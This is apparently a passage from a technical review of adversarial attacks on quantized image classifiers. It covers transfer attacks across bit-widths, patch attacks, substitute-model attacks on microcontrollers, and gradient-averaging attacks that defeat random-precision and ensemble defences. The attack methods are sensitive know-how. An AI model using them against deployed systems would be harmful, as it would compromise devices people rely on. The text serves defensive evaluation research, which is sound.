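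*Securing LLMs in the Wild* makes the stronger claim that adversarial examples from a full-precision network often work better on heavily quantized networks than on full-precision ones. The EEG results show no such difference at 8 bits, but they don't show what happens with much coarser rounding.

Results at 4 bits and below are harder to interpret. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tests quantized image classifiers with FGSM, PGD, a momentum variant of FGSM, and AutoAttack. At small ε, quantized networks kept more accuracy than full-precision ones, especially at 2 and 4 bits. As ε grew, the low-bit networks lost accuracy faster. The paper attributes the advantage at small ε to quantization weakening the perturbations.

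The faster loss of accuracy at larger ε rules out zero gradients, since a larger bound would not have helped the attacks if the gradients were zero. It also fits the crossover that Lin and colleagues measured in activations, where rounding removed small perturbations and enlarged bigger ones. But misleading gradients could produce the same pattern, because an attack with a small bound can flip only the neurons closest to their thresholds, and the straight-through estimator doesn't identify them. An attack that follows the decision boundary could help distinguish the two explanations. If rounding absorbs small perturbations, such an attack should need larger changes to fool the 4-bit network than to fool its full-precision original.

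## Whether adversarial examples carry over from one precision to another

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on another network and so can avoid the quantized network's unhelpful gradients. This is easier when developers quantize a well-known network for a phone or a camera, because the attacker may have the full-precision original, or a version at another bit-width, but not the one on the device.

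In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) consider it realistic that an attacker would know the architecture and have the same dataset, but not know how the developers quantized the network. If adversarial examples transferred badly between precisions, quantization would hinder this attacker even without making the network itself more robust.

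### Transfer to networks with 1 to 4 bits

Bernhard and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, at full precision and at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. At each bit-width, they trained one version with only the weights quantized and one with both weights and activations quantized.

They then made adversarial examples on the full-precision network with five attacks: FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, SPSA, Carlini-Wagner and ZOO. The first three could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255. SPSA changes all the pixels at random and estimates a gradient from the outputs. For the transfer tests, the researchers set the Carlini-Wagner attack to push images well past the decision boundary.

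The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when both weights and activations are quantized. Lower figures mean better transfer.

| Attack | Full precision (source) | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 58% | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| Iterated FGSM | 7% | 64% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 64% | 38% | 41% | 32% |
| SPSA | 0% | 64% | 28% | 38% | 23% |
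| ZOO | 0% | 77% | 84% | 76% | 83% |

When transferred from the source network, four of the five attacks cut the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 40% or less. On SVHN, the same four cut it from 95% to between 23% and 53%. Bernhard and colleagues call this transfer poor, and the transferred attacks are much weaker than those on the source network.

Only the fully binary network resisted all five attacks fairly well when the adversarial examples were made on the full-precision network. Binary activations seem to be the reason, since accuracy under iterated FGSM was 64% for the fully binary network but 28% for the network with only binary weights. Adversarial examples transferred even less well from the fully binary network to the full-precision one. Those made with SPSA reduced the fully binary network's accuracy to 16%, but the full-precision network still classified 81% of them correctly.

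### Shifted values and misaligned gradients

One of the two explanations that Bernhard and colleagues propose is what they call quantization shift, where rounding removes a perturbation. Their quantizer spaces its values evenly from 0 to 1, so 2 bits allow 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose an attack raises one activation from 0.35 to 0.45 and another from 0.45 to 0.55. After rounding, the changes are:

| Bits | Change from 0.35 to 0.45 | Change from 0.45 to 0.55 |
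|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.067 |

An adversarial example that depends on the left-hand change works at 3 and 4 bits but loses that change at 2 bits, whereas 2-bit rounding more than triples the right-hand change. Such losses and gains tend to cancel out on average, as with the activations considered earlier. Quantization shift should therefore do the most harm to adversarial examples that lie only just past the source network's decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back.

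Results for networks with quantized weights and full-precision activations also suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Under transferred FGSM, these networks kept 42%, 40% and 39% accuracy at 2, 3 and 4 bits, almost the same as the fully quantized networks. Rounding the activations therefore contributed very little to the poor transfer of FGSM above 1 bit. Bernhard and colleagues argue that rounding the weights can also cancel a perturbation, but it does so by changing the function the network computes.

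Their other explanation is that the two networks' gradients point in different directions. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between full-precision and quantized networks was fairly close to 0, and it was closest to 0 when one of the networks was fully binary.

If the loss is roughly linear near the image, moving along the source network's gradient raises the target's loss only in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients. For example, if a change of L2 length 0.5 along the target's own gradient is enough to fool it and the similarity is 0.25, a change along the source's gradient would need a length of about 2. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between networks with quite different gradients, but they need larger perturbations.

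However, the gradients may have differed because the quantized and full-precision networks were trained separately, rather than because of low precision. Training can lead two networks to different solutions even at the same precision. The researchers did not report how well adversarial examples transfer between two separately trained full-precision networks, which would have shown how much of the drop in transfer came from training alone. In the 8-bit EEG tests of *AERIAL*, by contrast, the gradients were almost perfectly aligned and adversarial examples transferred almost without loss.

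### Patches

If rounding and small differences between networks stop subtle perturbations from transferring, stronger ones should transfer better. Patch attacks make stronger changes by replacing a small region of the image with a conspicuous pattern. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 6×6 patch covers 3.5% of the pixels.

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made patches on full-precision networks and applied them to versions quantized to 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. The table shows how often the patches succeeded. A targeted patch succeeds only if it makes the network predict one particular class, while an untargeted one succeeds if it causes any error.

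| Network and patch | 32 bits | 8 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 87.2% | 83.7% | 80.7% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 87.2% | 84.7% | 81.5% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet, untargeted | 98.1% | not given | 64.9% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, untargeted | 89.1% | 60.1% | not given | 55.3% | 50.7% |
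| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, targeted | 84.7% | 49.6% | 65.3% | 50.5% | 58.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, targeted | 95.8% | 39.7% | 63.8% | 48.7% | 40.7% |

The success rate of untargeted patches on CIFAR-10 fell by only 10 to 13 percentage points between 32 and 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues conclude that quantization does not stop patch attacks, and a model that is fooled 50% of the time is certainly not protected. But success rates fell much more on ImageNet and with targeted patches, so quantization has little effect only in the easiest of these tests. The figures are also inconsistent in places. A 6×6 patch fooled an 8-bit ResNet-20 83.7% of the time, while a larger 10×10 patch succeeded only 57.5% of the time in a separate test of defences.

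A large change survives rounding because rounding can alter it by at most one step. With the 2-bit values above, a change of 0.1 becomes either 0 or 0.333. A change of 0.8 becomes either 0.667 or 1, so most of it always remains. Guesmi and colleagues saw this in the networks' activations, which were unusually high where the patch was, even at 2 bits.

LAVAN, the attack used for the untargeted patches, also helps them transfer. It optimizes each pattern over many images and positions, so the pattern cannot depend on the exact pixel values around it. Moving the patch by 18 pixels in both directions lowered its success rate on ResNet-56 by only 4 points at full precision and 3 points at 2 bits.

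Guesmi and colleagues also ran PGD at the same five precisions. All the networks kept fairly high accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.005. With limits between 0.01 and 0.02, the full-precision network lost the most accuracy, and the 2-bit and 4-bit networks did slightly better than the 8-bit one. At 0.04, or about 10/255, accuracy was close to zero at every precision. So perturbations spread across the whole image, not just those confined to a patch, can defeat a quantized network.

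The gradients in these tests differed more than rounding alone is likely to explain. For patch attacks, the gradient similarity between the full-precision and 8-bit networks was only 0.28, although 8-bit rounding barely changes a network's weights. The researchers trained these networks with simulated quantization, which probably caused much of the difference.

### 8-bit networks on small devices

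Developers usually quantize neural networks that run on microcontrollers because these chips have so little memory. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested three such networks, each quantized after training to 8 bits and to 16 bits, the two options that TensorFlow Lite Micro allows. Their CIFAR-10 network was 88.3% accurate at full precision, 88.2% at 16 bits and 87.5% at 8 bits.

The table gives the network's accuracy under attack. The direct attacks ran separately on each version and used only that version's outputs. For the transferred attacks, Costa and Pinto made adversarial examples on the full-precision network, rounded them to the target version's precision and fed them to that version.

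| Attack | Full precision | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, direct | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack (L-infinity), direct | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack (L2), direct | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% |
| Boundary Attack, direct | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA, direct | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| JSMA, transferred | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% |

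The 8-bit network looks more robust to several attacks, but the DeepFool result is weak evidence of how it would perform against strong attackers. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Here it changed each colour value by about 0.001 on average, about a quarter of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding the image back to 8 bits removes a change that small. Even at 16 bits, where rounding is very fine, accuracy rose from 6.6% to 46.1%, because the examples were so close to the boundary that tiny differences between the networks put many of them back on the correct side.

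Results from the Square Attack show that the 8-bit network is less robust than direct attacks suggest. Running the L-infinity version directly on the 8-bit network left its accuracy at 82.3%. When Costa and Pinto instead ran the attack on the full-precision network and transferred the examples to the 8-bit one, accuracy fell to 29.9%. The direct attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 52% of the test images. Costa and Pinto recognize this as gradient masking.

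Rounding the output probably contributes. If the device stores class probabilities with 8 bits, they can change only in steps of about 0.004. A network that gives a class 99.9% probability may report the same value after many small changes to the image, so an attacker using the Square Attack cannot tell which changes helped.

Costa and Pinto also conclude that lower precision moves the decision boundary farther from the data. Their best evidence comes from the Boundary Attack, which follows the boundary using only the predicted class. It fooled the 8-bit network as often as the others, but the average L2 length of its changes rose from 0.19 at full precision to 1.38 at 8 bits. Yet in the Square Attack examples that transferred so well, the changes averaged only about 0.65 on the source network. The Boundary Attack had probably missed closer adversarial examples, so its distances overstate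 the network's robustness.

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, object that such tests used attacks designed for full-precision networks and not adapted to quantized hardware. In their alternative, the attacker sends 50,000 images to the device and trains a full-precision substitute on the images and the device's predicted classes. The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD on the substitute, whose gradients are usable, and tries the resulting adversarial examples on the device.

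The substitutes agreed with the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network on about 83% of images. With a bound of 8/255, PGD examples made on a substitute reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The same method reduced the full-precision network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%. The 8-bit network did not keep more accuracy than the full-precision network, which suggests that 8-bit rounding does not stop transferred examples from working.

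The attack's nearly equal effect on both networks does not support Huckelberry and colleagues' description of it as exploiting weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. It beats some older attacks on the 8-bit network because it avoids the obstacles that rounding creates for them. Part of its lead also comes from a larger perturbation, since Huckelberry and colleagues compare it at 0.03 with the L-infinity Square Attack at 0.01. It worked much less well on Visual Wake Words, a dataset for detecting whether a person is in the picture, where it lowered 8-bit accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4%.

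The attack saves time because it needs only one round of queries. On three microcontroller boards, collecting the answers to its CIFAR-10 queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours. The L-infinity Square Attack would take 9 to 68 hours because it sends new queries for every image.

### Attacks built to transfer

An attacker who doesn't know the target's bit-width can also prepare for several at once. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) first measured ordinary transfer on ImageNet, using a momentum variant of FGSM with a bound of 16/255. Examples from a full-precision ResNet-18 fooled the 8-bit version 99.0% of the time and the 2-bit version 85.4% of the time. This bound is twice the usual one, which may be why success rates fell so much less than in Bernhard and colleagues' experiments.

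Adversarial examples usually transferred better to a different architecture when the source network was coarsely quantized rather than full-precision. Examples from a full-precision ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-18 networks of six bit-widths 85.7% of the time on average, while those from a 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled them 93.5% of the time. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, the average rose from 79.2% with a full-precision source to 83.0% with a 2-bit source, although the 2-bit source did slightly worse against the full-precision target.

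*TREND* (2020) also reports, from tests on networks with rounded inputs, that transfer depends on the source network. Adversarial examples transferred better from networks with more than 2 bits per colour value, and networks with 1 or 2 bits were harder to attack. Input rounding moved the decision boundary away from the image in most directions, but transferred attacks still succeeded in some directions.

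Yang and colleagues then trained a substitute specifically for transfer. They fine-tuned a single network to minimize the sum of its losses at several bit-widths:

Σ over bit-widths q, Σ over images i: loss(f_q(x_i), y_i)

where f_q is the network quantized to q bits. During the attack, the substitute also runs at more than one precision. An adversarial example then has to work on several grids, so it cannot depend on changes that survive on only one of them, and the training brings the substitute's gradients closer to those of quantized targets. Fine-tuning takes a single pass through the training data. Yang and colleagues report that this improved on the best earlier attack against quantized networks by at least 2.6 points, but they give the largest gain as 31.1 points in one place and 11.8 in another.

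### When the attacker has the quantized network

Poor transfer mainly hinders an attacker who has only the full-precision network, cannot query the device and must keep the perturbation small. Bernhard and colleagues tried to strengthen this obstacle by combining networks of several precisions. But they acknowledge that an attacker could guess from the hardware how the developers quantized the network and build a similar version. If the developers used a standard 8-bit conversion tool and public weights, that version could closely match the deployed network.

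An attacker who extracts the quantized network from the device can attack it directly instead of relying on transfer. When Bernhard and colleagues did this to their fully quantized CIFAR-10 networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack left 5% to 9% accuracy at 2 to 4 bits, compared with 32% to 41% for transferred examples. SPSA, which needs only the network's outputs, left 0%. The fully binary network had kept 64% accuracy under transferred examples from either attack, but fell to 11% and 16% under the direct attacks.

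*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) reports that some direct attacks on quantized networks still succeed at high rates but need larger perturbations. The networks may be somewhat more robust, or the attacks may have overestimated the distances because their search was imprecise, as happened with the Boundary Attack at 8 bits.

Differences between precisions can also hurt the defender, because an input that is harmless to the original network may fool the quantized one. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) tests whether such inputs exist for language models. Developers therefore need to test the version they deploy, not just the full-precision network.

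## Random and mixed precision as a defence

If an adversarial example made for one precision often fails at another, a defender might benefit from using several precisions. The network could pick its precision at random for each input, or versions at different precisions could vote on the answer. Either way, the attacker would have to prepare for every precision in use.

Poor transfer between precisions supports this defence less than it seems to. A transfer test measures whether adversarial examples made for the 4-bit version also fool the 8-bit version. But an attacker who knows about the defence will look for small changes that fool both versions at once, so the defence needs such changes to be rare.

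### Drawing binary weights at random

Galloway and colleagues tried a version of this in 2017 with binary networks on MNIST. For one hidden layer, they kept a full-precision copy w of each weight and drew its binary value afresh every time the network ran. The value was +1 with probability

p = clip((w + 1) / 2, 0, 1)

and −1 otherwise, where the clip keeps p between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.2 therefore becomes +1 in 60% of runs, and a weight of 0.9 in 95%. For any w between −1 and 1, the average of the drawn values is 2p − 1, which is w itself. Over many runs, the layer's sums average out to what the full-precision weights would give.

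The attacker in the main test had white-box access and knew the stored weights, but not which values the network would draw next. The table shows accuracy after 100 iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reduced nearly all the full-precision networks to zero accuracy.

| Kernels in first layer | Fixed binary weights | Random binary weights | Clean error with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
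| 64 | 7% | 71% | 8% |
| 128 | 12% | 57% | 5% |
| 256 | 22% | 46% | 3% |

Galloway and colleagues explain that the network and its gradients change at every step of the attack, so a direction that helps at one step may not help at the next. The effect of width fits this explanation. A neuron in a wider layer adds up more random weights, and their randomness partly cancels, so the gradients should be less noisy and the attack should do better. The same cancellation would explain why the wider networks make fewer errors on clean images.

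But a noisy gradient only slows the attacker down. When the attack ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 100, the 64-kernel network's accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. As with the fixed binary networks, the remaining accuracy shows only that the search was incomplete.

### Averaging gradients over the randomness

The standard answer to a random defence is to attack its average behaviour. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the method, called Expectation over Transformation. Let r stand for the network's random choices and f_r for the network that results from them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

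∇ₓ E_r[loss(f_r(x))] = E_r[∇ₓ loss(f_r(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ loss(f_rᵢ(x))

where the sum runs over n independent draws r₁ to rₙ. The attacker runs the network n times on the same image, averages the n gradients and takes one ordinary PGD step with the result.

Suppose a pixel affects the loss only through the weight of 0.2, which is drawn at random as +1 or −1 with an average of 0.2, and the pixel's gradient equals the drawn weight. An attacker who uses one draw moves the pixel in the right direction 60% of the time. Averaging 25 draws gives the right direction about 85% of the time, and averaging 100 draws gives it about 98% of the time.

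An iterative attack also does some of this averaging, even if it isn't designed to. If it takes 100 small steps on that pixel, about 60 go the right way and 40 the wrong way, which moves the pixel a net 20 steps the right way. This is probably why running the attack for longer worked against the random networks.

The main drawback of averaging is the extra computation. One hundred steps with 100 draws each need 10,000 gradients, ten times as many as the 1,000-iteration attack. Averaging also doesn't remove systematic errors. If the straight-through estimator makes the same error in the slope on every draw, the average will contain that error too.

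Galloway and colleagues report no attack that averages over draws of the random weights, so the accuracy their random networks would keep against one is unknown. In another test, they trained networks on PGD examples and attacked them with FGSM examples made on a separate substitute network, with a bound of 0.3. Noisy gradients could not have affected this result, because the attack did not use the target networks' gradients. Full-precision networks kept 96% to 97% accuracy and binary networks with a scaling factor kept 95% to 96%, but networks with random weights kept only 56% to 78%. Full-precision networks without adversarial training had kept 73% to 79%.

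In that test, adversarial training provided all of the protection, and random weights removed most or all of it. Galloway and colleagues conclude that PGD training worked better there because it improves the decision boundary, whereas randomness only confuses the attacker.

### EMPIR

A defence can also combine networks of different fixed precisions instead of varying precision at random. Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, combined one full-precision network with two networks at 2 to 4 bits, each trained from a different random starting point. The full-precision network was meant to provide accuracy on clean images, and the other two were meant to provide robustness. All three classify the image, and the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes. Because low-precision networks need little computation and memory, the ensemble needed less than 25% more of each than a single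 full-precision network.

Sen and colleagues tested it with four white-box attacks. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly and, unlike PGD, starts from the original image. FGSM, BIM and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the accuracies.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full precision | 98.9% | 3.7% | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
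| MNIST, EMPIR | 98.9% | 86.7% | 67.1% | 18.6% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 74.5% | 13.4% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, EMPIR | 72.6% | 48.5% | 20.5% | 24.6% | 13.6% |
| ImageNet, full precision | 53.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet, EMPIR | 55.1% | 29.4% | 21.7% | 20.7% | 11.8% |

Sen and colleagues report gains of 42.6 points on MNIST, 15.2 on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 on ImageNet, averaged over the four attacks. An attacker would use whichever attack works best, and by that measure the gains shrink to 16.7, 3.3 and 1.8 points.

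Some of EMPIR's gain comes from using three networks, regardless of their precision. On MNIST under FGSM, accuracy was 14.3% for one full-precision network, 31% for an ensemble of three such networks, and 67.1% for EMPIR.

The gap between BIM and PGD is a warning sign, because the two attacks differ mainly in where they start. On CIFAR-10, the choice of starting point changed EMPIR's accuracy by 11 points but the single network's by only about 1. When Sen and colleagues built the MNIST ensemble from networks trained on FGSM examples, its accuracy was 33.2% under BIM and 5.2% under PGD. Tramèr and colleagues found an odd gap between the same two attacks in another ensemble defence and took it as a hint that the attacks had not finished their search.

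The way Sen and colleagues computed the gradient may have contributed. At each step, they averaged the gradients of only the networks that had voted for the winning class. If two networks classify an image as "ship" and the attack has already changed the third network's output to "plane", the average leaves out the third network's gradient, so the next step could change its output back to "ship".

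Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler loss. They averaged the class probabilities of all three networks,

f̂(x)ᵢ = (f₁(x)ᵢ + f₂(x)ᵢ + f₃(x)ᵢ) / 3

and ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss of this average. This is the same idea as averaging over random draws, except that with three known networks the average is exact. They kept a straight-through style of estimate for the rounding steps, which Sen and colleagues' code already included.

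| Attack on EMPIR, CIFAR-10 | Largest change per value | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.6% |
| PGD by Sen and colleagues | 0.1 | 40 | 13.6% |
| PGD on averaged probabilities | 0.031 | 100 | 1.5% |

The new attack did far more damage with less than a third of the perturbation, even though its loss matched the voting rule poorly. Suppose two networks give the wrong class a probability of 0.6 and the third gives it 0. The attacker wins the vote two to one, but the average probability of the wrong class is only 0.4, so the loss still counts the image as correctly classified. Tramèr and colleagues had planned to fix this mismatch if necessary, but didn't need to. They ran the attack only on the CIFAR-10 ensemble, so the MNIST and ImageNet figures have no comparable correction.

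Their result agrees with He and colleagues' 2017 conclusion that combining weak defences does not make a strong one. It also undercuts EMPIR's claimed advantage over adversarial training. In Sen and colleagues' comparison, a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples had only 8.5% accuracy under PGD, less than an undefended network. But they had trained it with perturbations of up to 0.3, about ten times the usual bound. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255 (about 0.031) kept 46% accuracy at that bound.

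### Choosing a precision for each input

Later work adds random precision to adversarial training. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between versions of an adversarially trained network that are quantized to different precisions after training. Its proposed defence varies the precision at random during both training and inference, and the paper claims that this makes quantized networks much more robust than their full-precision counterparts.

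Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, describe a closely related method, Random Precision Switch, together with a chip designed to run it. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a bit-width q at random from a fixed list and quantize the network to q bits.
2. Run seven steps of PGD against this q-bit version.
3. Update the shared weights so that the q-bit version classifies the resulting images correctly.

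The network keeps separate normalization statistics for each bit-width, which maintains accuracy when the precision changes and makes adversarial examples transfer less well. For each input at inference, the network picks a bit-width at random from a list and quantizes both weights and activations to it. When attacks seem unlikely, the owner can limit the list to low bit-widths to save energy.

The evidence for the method comes from making attacks at one precision and testing them at another. Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on adversarial examples with an 8-bit quantizer. They made PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples at each precision and tested them at every precision. When the precisions matched, low-precision versions were less robust, in line with what Lin and colleagues had found. The examples worked less well when the precisions differed, however close they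 were. Averaged over all precisions, accuracy was higher than for full-precision networks with the same kind of adversarial training. Those full-precision networks kept 51.2% accuracy when trained with seven-step PGD and 47.1% with a faster single-step method.

Adversarial training provides most of the protection. An undefended network usually has close to 0% accuracy under PGD, so adversarial training alone adds about 50 points in those baselines. Fu, Zhao and colleagues report an improvement of up to 24.48% from their method, the best case across six networks and four datasets.

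In these transfer tests the attacker knows the weights but prepares for a single precision, and the network then switches to another. Fu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference in rounding between the two precisions shields the network, and that gradient attacks cannot learn this difference. Yet rounding at a given bit-width is not random. An attacker who knows the list Q of possible bit-widths can compute every version of the network and follow

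(1/|Q|) · Σ over q in Q: ∇ₓ loss(f_q(x))

With six bit-widths, this takes six times as much computation as ordinary PGD and has no sampling error. Yang and colleagues' transfer attack, which tuned a substitute model to work at several bit-widths, showed that targeting many precisions at once is practical.

Suppose a network picks at random among six bit-widths, and its accuracy under attack is 45% when the attacker guesses the right one and 65% otherwise. An attacker who always prepares for one bit-width leaves an average accuracy of about 62%, an apparent gain of 11 points over the full-precision network's 51%. If a perturbation computed from the average gradient across bit-widths holds accuracy to 50% at every one, the gain disappears. Such a perturbation may not exist for many images, in which case random precision provides real protection. Only an averaged attack can distinguish these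 cases, so confidence in a reported gain should depend on the quality of that attack.

Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting, for each image, the one that works best. A thorough test of random precision would include attacks on each bit-width separately and an attack on their average.

Random choice has a further weakness when the attacker can try again. If an image fools only one of six versions, each submission has a 1/6 chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten submissions succeeds is about 84%. The defence would therefore add little protection where a single success is enough, as in unlocking a phone.

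### Random bit-widths against patches

Patches are also a problem for random precision, because they transfer between precisions much better than faint perturbations do. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, from March 2025, tested Double-Win Quant against patches on CIFAR-10. They fooled the defended network 82.4% of the time at 8 bits and 76.4% at 2 bits, about as often as they fooled networks with no defence.

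The paper proposes a replacement called QADT-R, which uses randomness only during training. At each step, the training program randomly picks bit-widths for the weights and activations from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2. It creates an adversarial patch under simulated quantization, pastes it into the image and trains the network to classify the result correctly. On half of the steps, it also adds noise to the gradients. The finished network runs at one fixed bit-width, so an attacker can target that version directly without averaging over random choices.

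The table shows how often patches from the LAVAN attack succeeded on CIFAR-10. "New patches" differ in structure, scale and quantization from those used in training.

| Defence | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on patches | 51.4% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 39.7% |
| Ordinary training on patches, new patches | 77.2% | 73.7% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| QADT-R | 28.5% | 24.2% | 20.5% | 19.3% |
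| QADT-R, new patches | 30.1% | 26.7% | 22.3% | 21.0% |

QADT-R's advantage is largest on new patches, which suggests that it learns something more general than the training patches. However, these results measure generalization more than robustness to an attacker who adapts to the defence. The paper reports no attack that optimizes a patch over all the bit-widths together, which would be the natural test for an attacker who doesn't know the deployed bit-width.

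Random bit-widths account for only a small part of QADT-R's improvement. Removing them raised the success rate of patches on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points. Creating the patches without simulated quantization raised it by 8 to 10 points, and leaving out the gradient noise raised it by 2 to 3, although the researchers describe the noise as the most important component. Patches fooled comparable undefended 8-bit networks more than 80% of the time, compared with about 25% for the full defence, so most of the gain must come simply from training on patches.

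Even the 5 points are uncertain, because the paper's figures conflict. For the complete defence on CIFAR-10 at 2 bits, the patches' success rate is 19.3% in the main results but 31.3% in the component tests. The success rate also falls with fewer bits in the main results but rises in the component tests. The paper also understates the loss of clean accuracy. It reports a loss of less than 2%, which holds on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits accuracy fell from 87.8% to 84.3%.

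In later work by the same researchers, *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) trains one set of weights at several bit-widths and penalizes the network when its internal features or its gradients are similar at two of them. They report that this lowers the success rate of patches by over 40% on combinations of patch and bit-width not seen in training, and reduces clean accuracy by about 2%. As with QADT-R, the deployed network uses a single bit-width.

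Their measurements also count against the reasoning behind random precision. The gradients of the full-precision network and its 5-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.06. But patches made at full precision fooled a 2-bit ResNet-56 in 73% of cases.

Guesmi and colleagues attribute the transfer to a hidden similarity between the networks' gradients. They compared the gradients as images, using a standard descriptor that records the direction of edges in each small region, and found similarities of 0.80 to 0.82. But these scores hardly vary between pairs of networks whose ordinary cosine similarity ranges from 0.05 to 0.25. The descriptor also contains no negative numbers, so even unrelated images can score well above zero. A comparison with the gradients of an unrelated network would show whether 0.8 is high. A simpler explanation,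 from the earlier patch experiments, is that a conspicuous pattern produces changes too large for rounding at any precision to remove.

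## Quantizing networks that were trained to resist attack

In the tests of random precision, most of the protection came from adversarial training. A developer who relies on it may still have to quantize the network to fit it on a small device, and needs to know whether the network stays robust. In published tests, robustness has stayed almost the same, dropped by several points or disappeared, depending on how the researchers quantized the network.

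### Where quantization enters adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that minimize the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause:

minimize over w: (1/N) · Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here w stands for the network's weights, N for the number of training images, and δ for the attacker's change to image xᵢ, whose correct class is yᵢ. Finding the true maximum is too hard, so the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each image and trains on the result. Seven steps of PGD add seven gradient computations to each training step.

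A developer can train a robust network in full precision and then convert it with PTQ. They can also combine adversarial training with QAT, running PGD against the quantized network so that the weights adapt to rounding and attacks together. QADT-R did this with adversarial patches. A third option, which Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) recommend in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, is to quantize an ordinary network first and then train it on adversarial examples for a few epochs.

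### Adversarial training with binary weights

Gupta and Ajanthan adversarially trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in full precision and three with binary weights. They used seven steps of PGD with a bound of 8/255. Of the three binary methods, BC rounds a full-precision copy of the weights to −1 or +1 at every training step, while the two tanh methods push the weights towards those values gradually. The table shows accuracy under attack at the same bound. The last column gives the result for the better of the two ways of rescaling the logits.

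| Network | PGD | Brendel & Bethge attack | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.7% | 48.4% | 47.2% |
| Binary weights, BC | 41.3% | 40.1% | 39.3% |
| Binary weights, GD-tanh | 42.8% | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| Binary weights, MD-tanh-S | 41.3% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Under the strongest attack, the binary networks were 5 to 8 points less accurate than the full-precision network. The gap was similar under the gradient-free Square Attack (54.1% accuracy for full precision and 46.7% for MD-tanh-S). Rescaling the logits lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on each of these networks, so the kind of gradient masking that made normally trained binary networks look robust had little effect here.

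Without adversarial training, binary networks fell to about 0% accuracy under the same attack, so adversarial training made them about 40 points more robust. This was a little less than a full-precision network would have gained, and some of the difference may come from lower accuracy on clean images. Tao and Wong also found that training on adversarial examples protected low-bit CIFAR-10 networks better than the penalty used in Defensive Quantization.

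### Rounding a robust network to 3 bits

Rounding the weights after adversarial training can do far more damage. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, by Song, Fallon and Li, rounded the weights of normally and adversarially trained networks to 3 bits on an evenly spaced grid. It also tested feedback learning, which estimates a trained network's decision boundary and retrains the network on examples chosen to push the boundary away from the data.

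| Dataset and training | Clean, full precision | Clean, 3 bits | PGD, full precision | PGD, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 99.2% | 99.0% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.4% | 42.7% | 97.8% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 95.0% | 47.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 19.8% | 66.8% | 17.9% |
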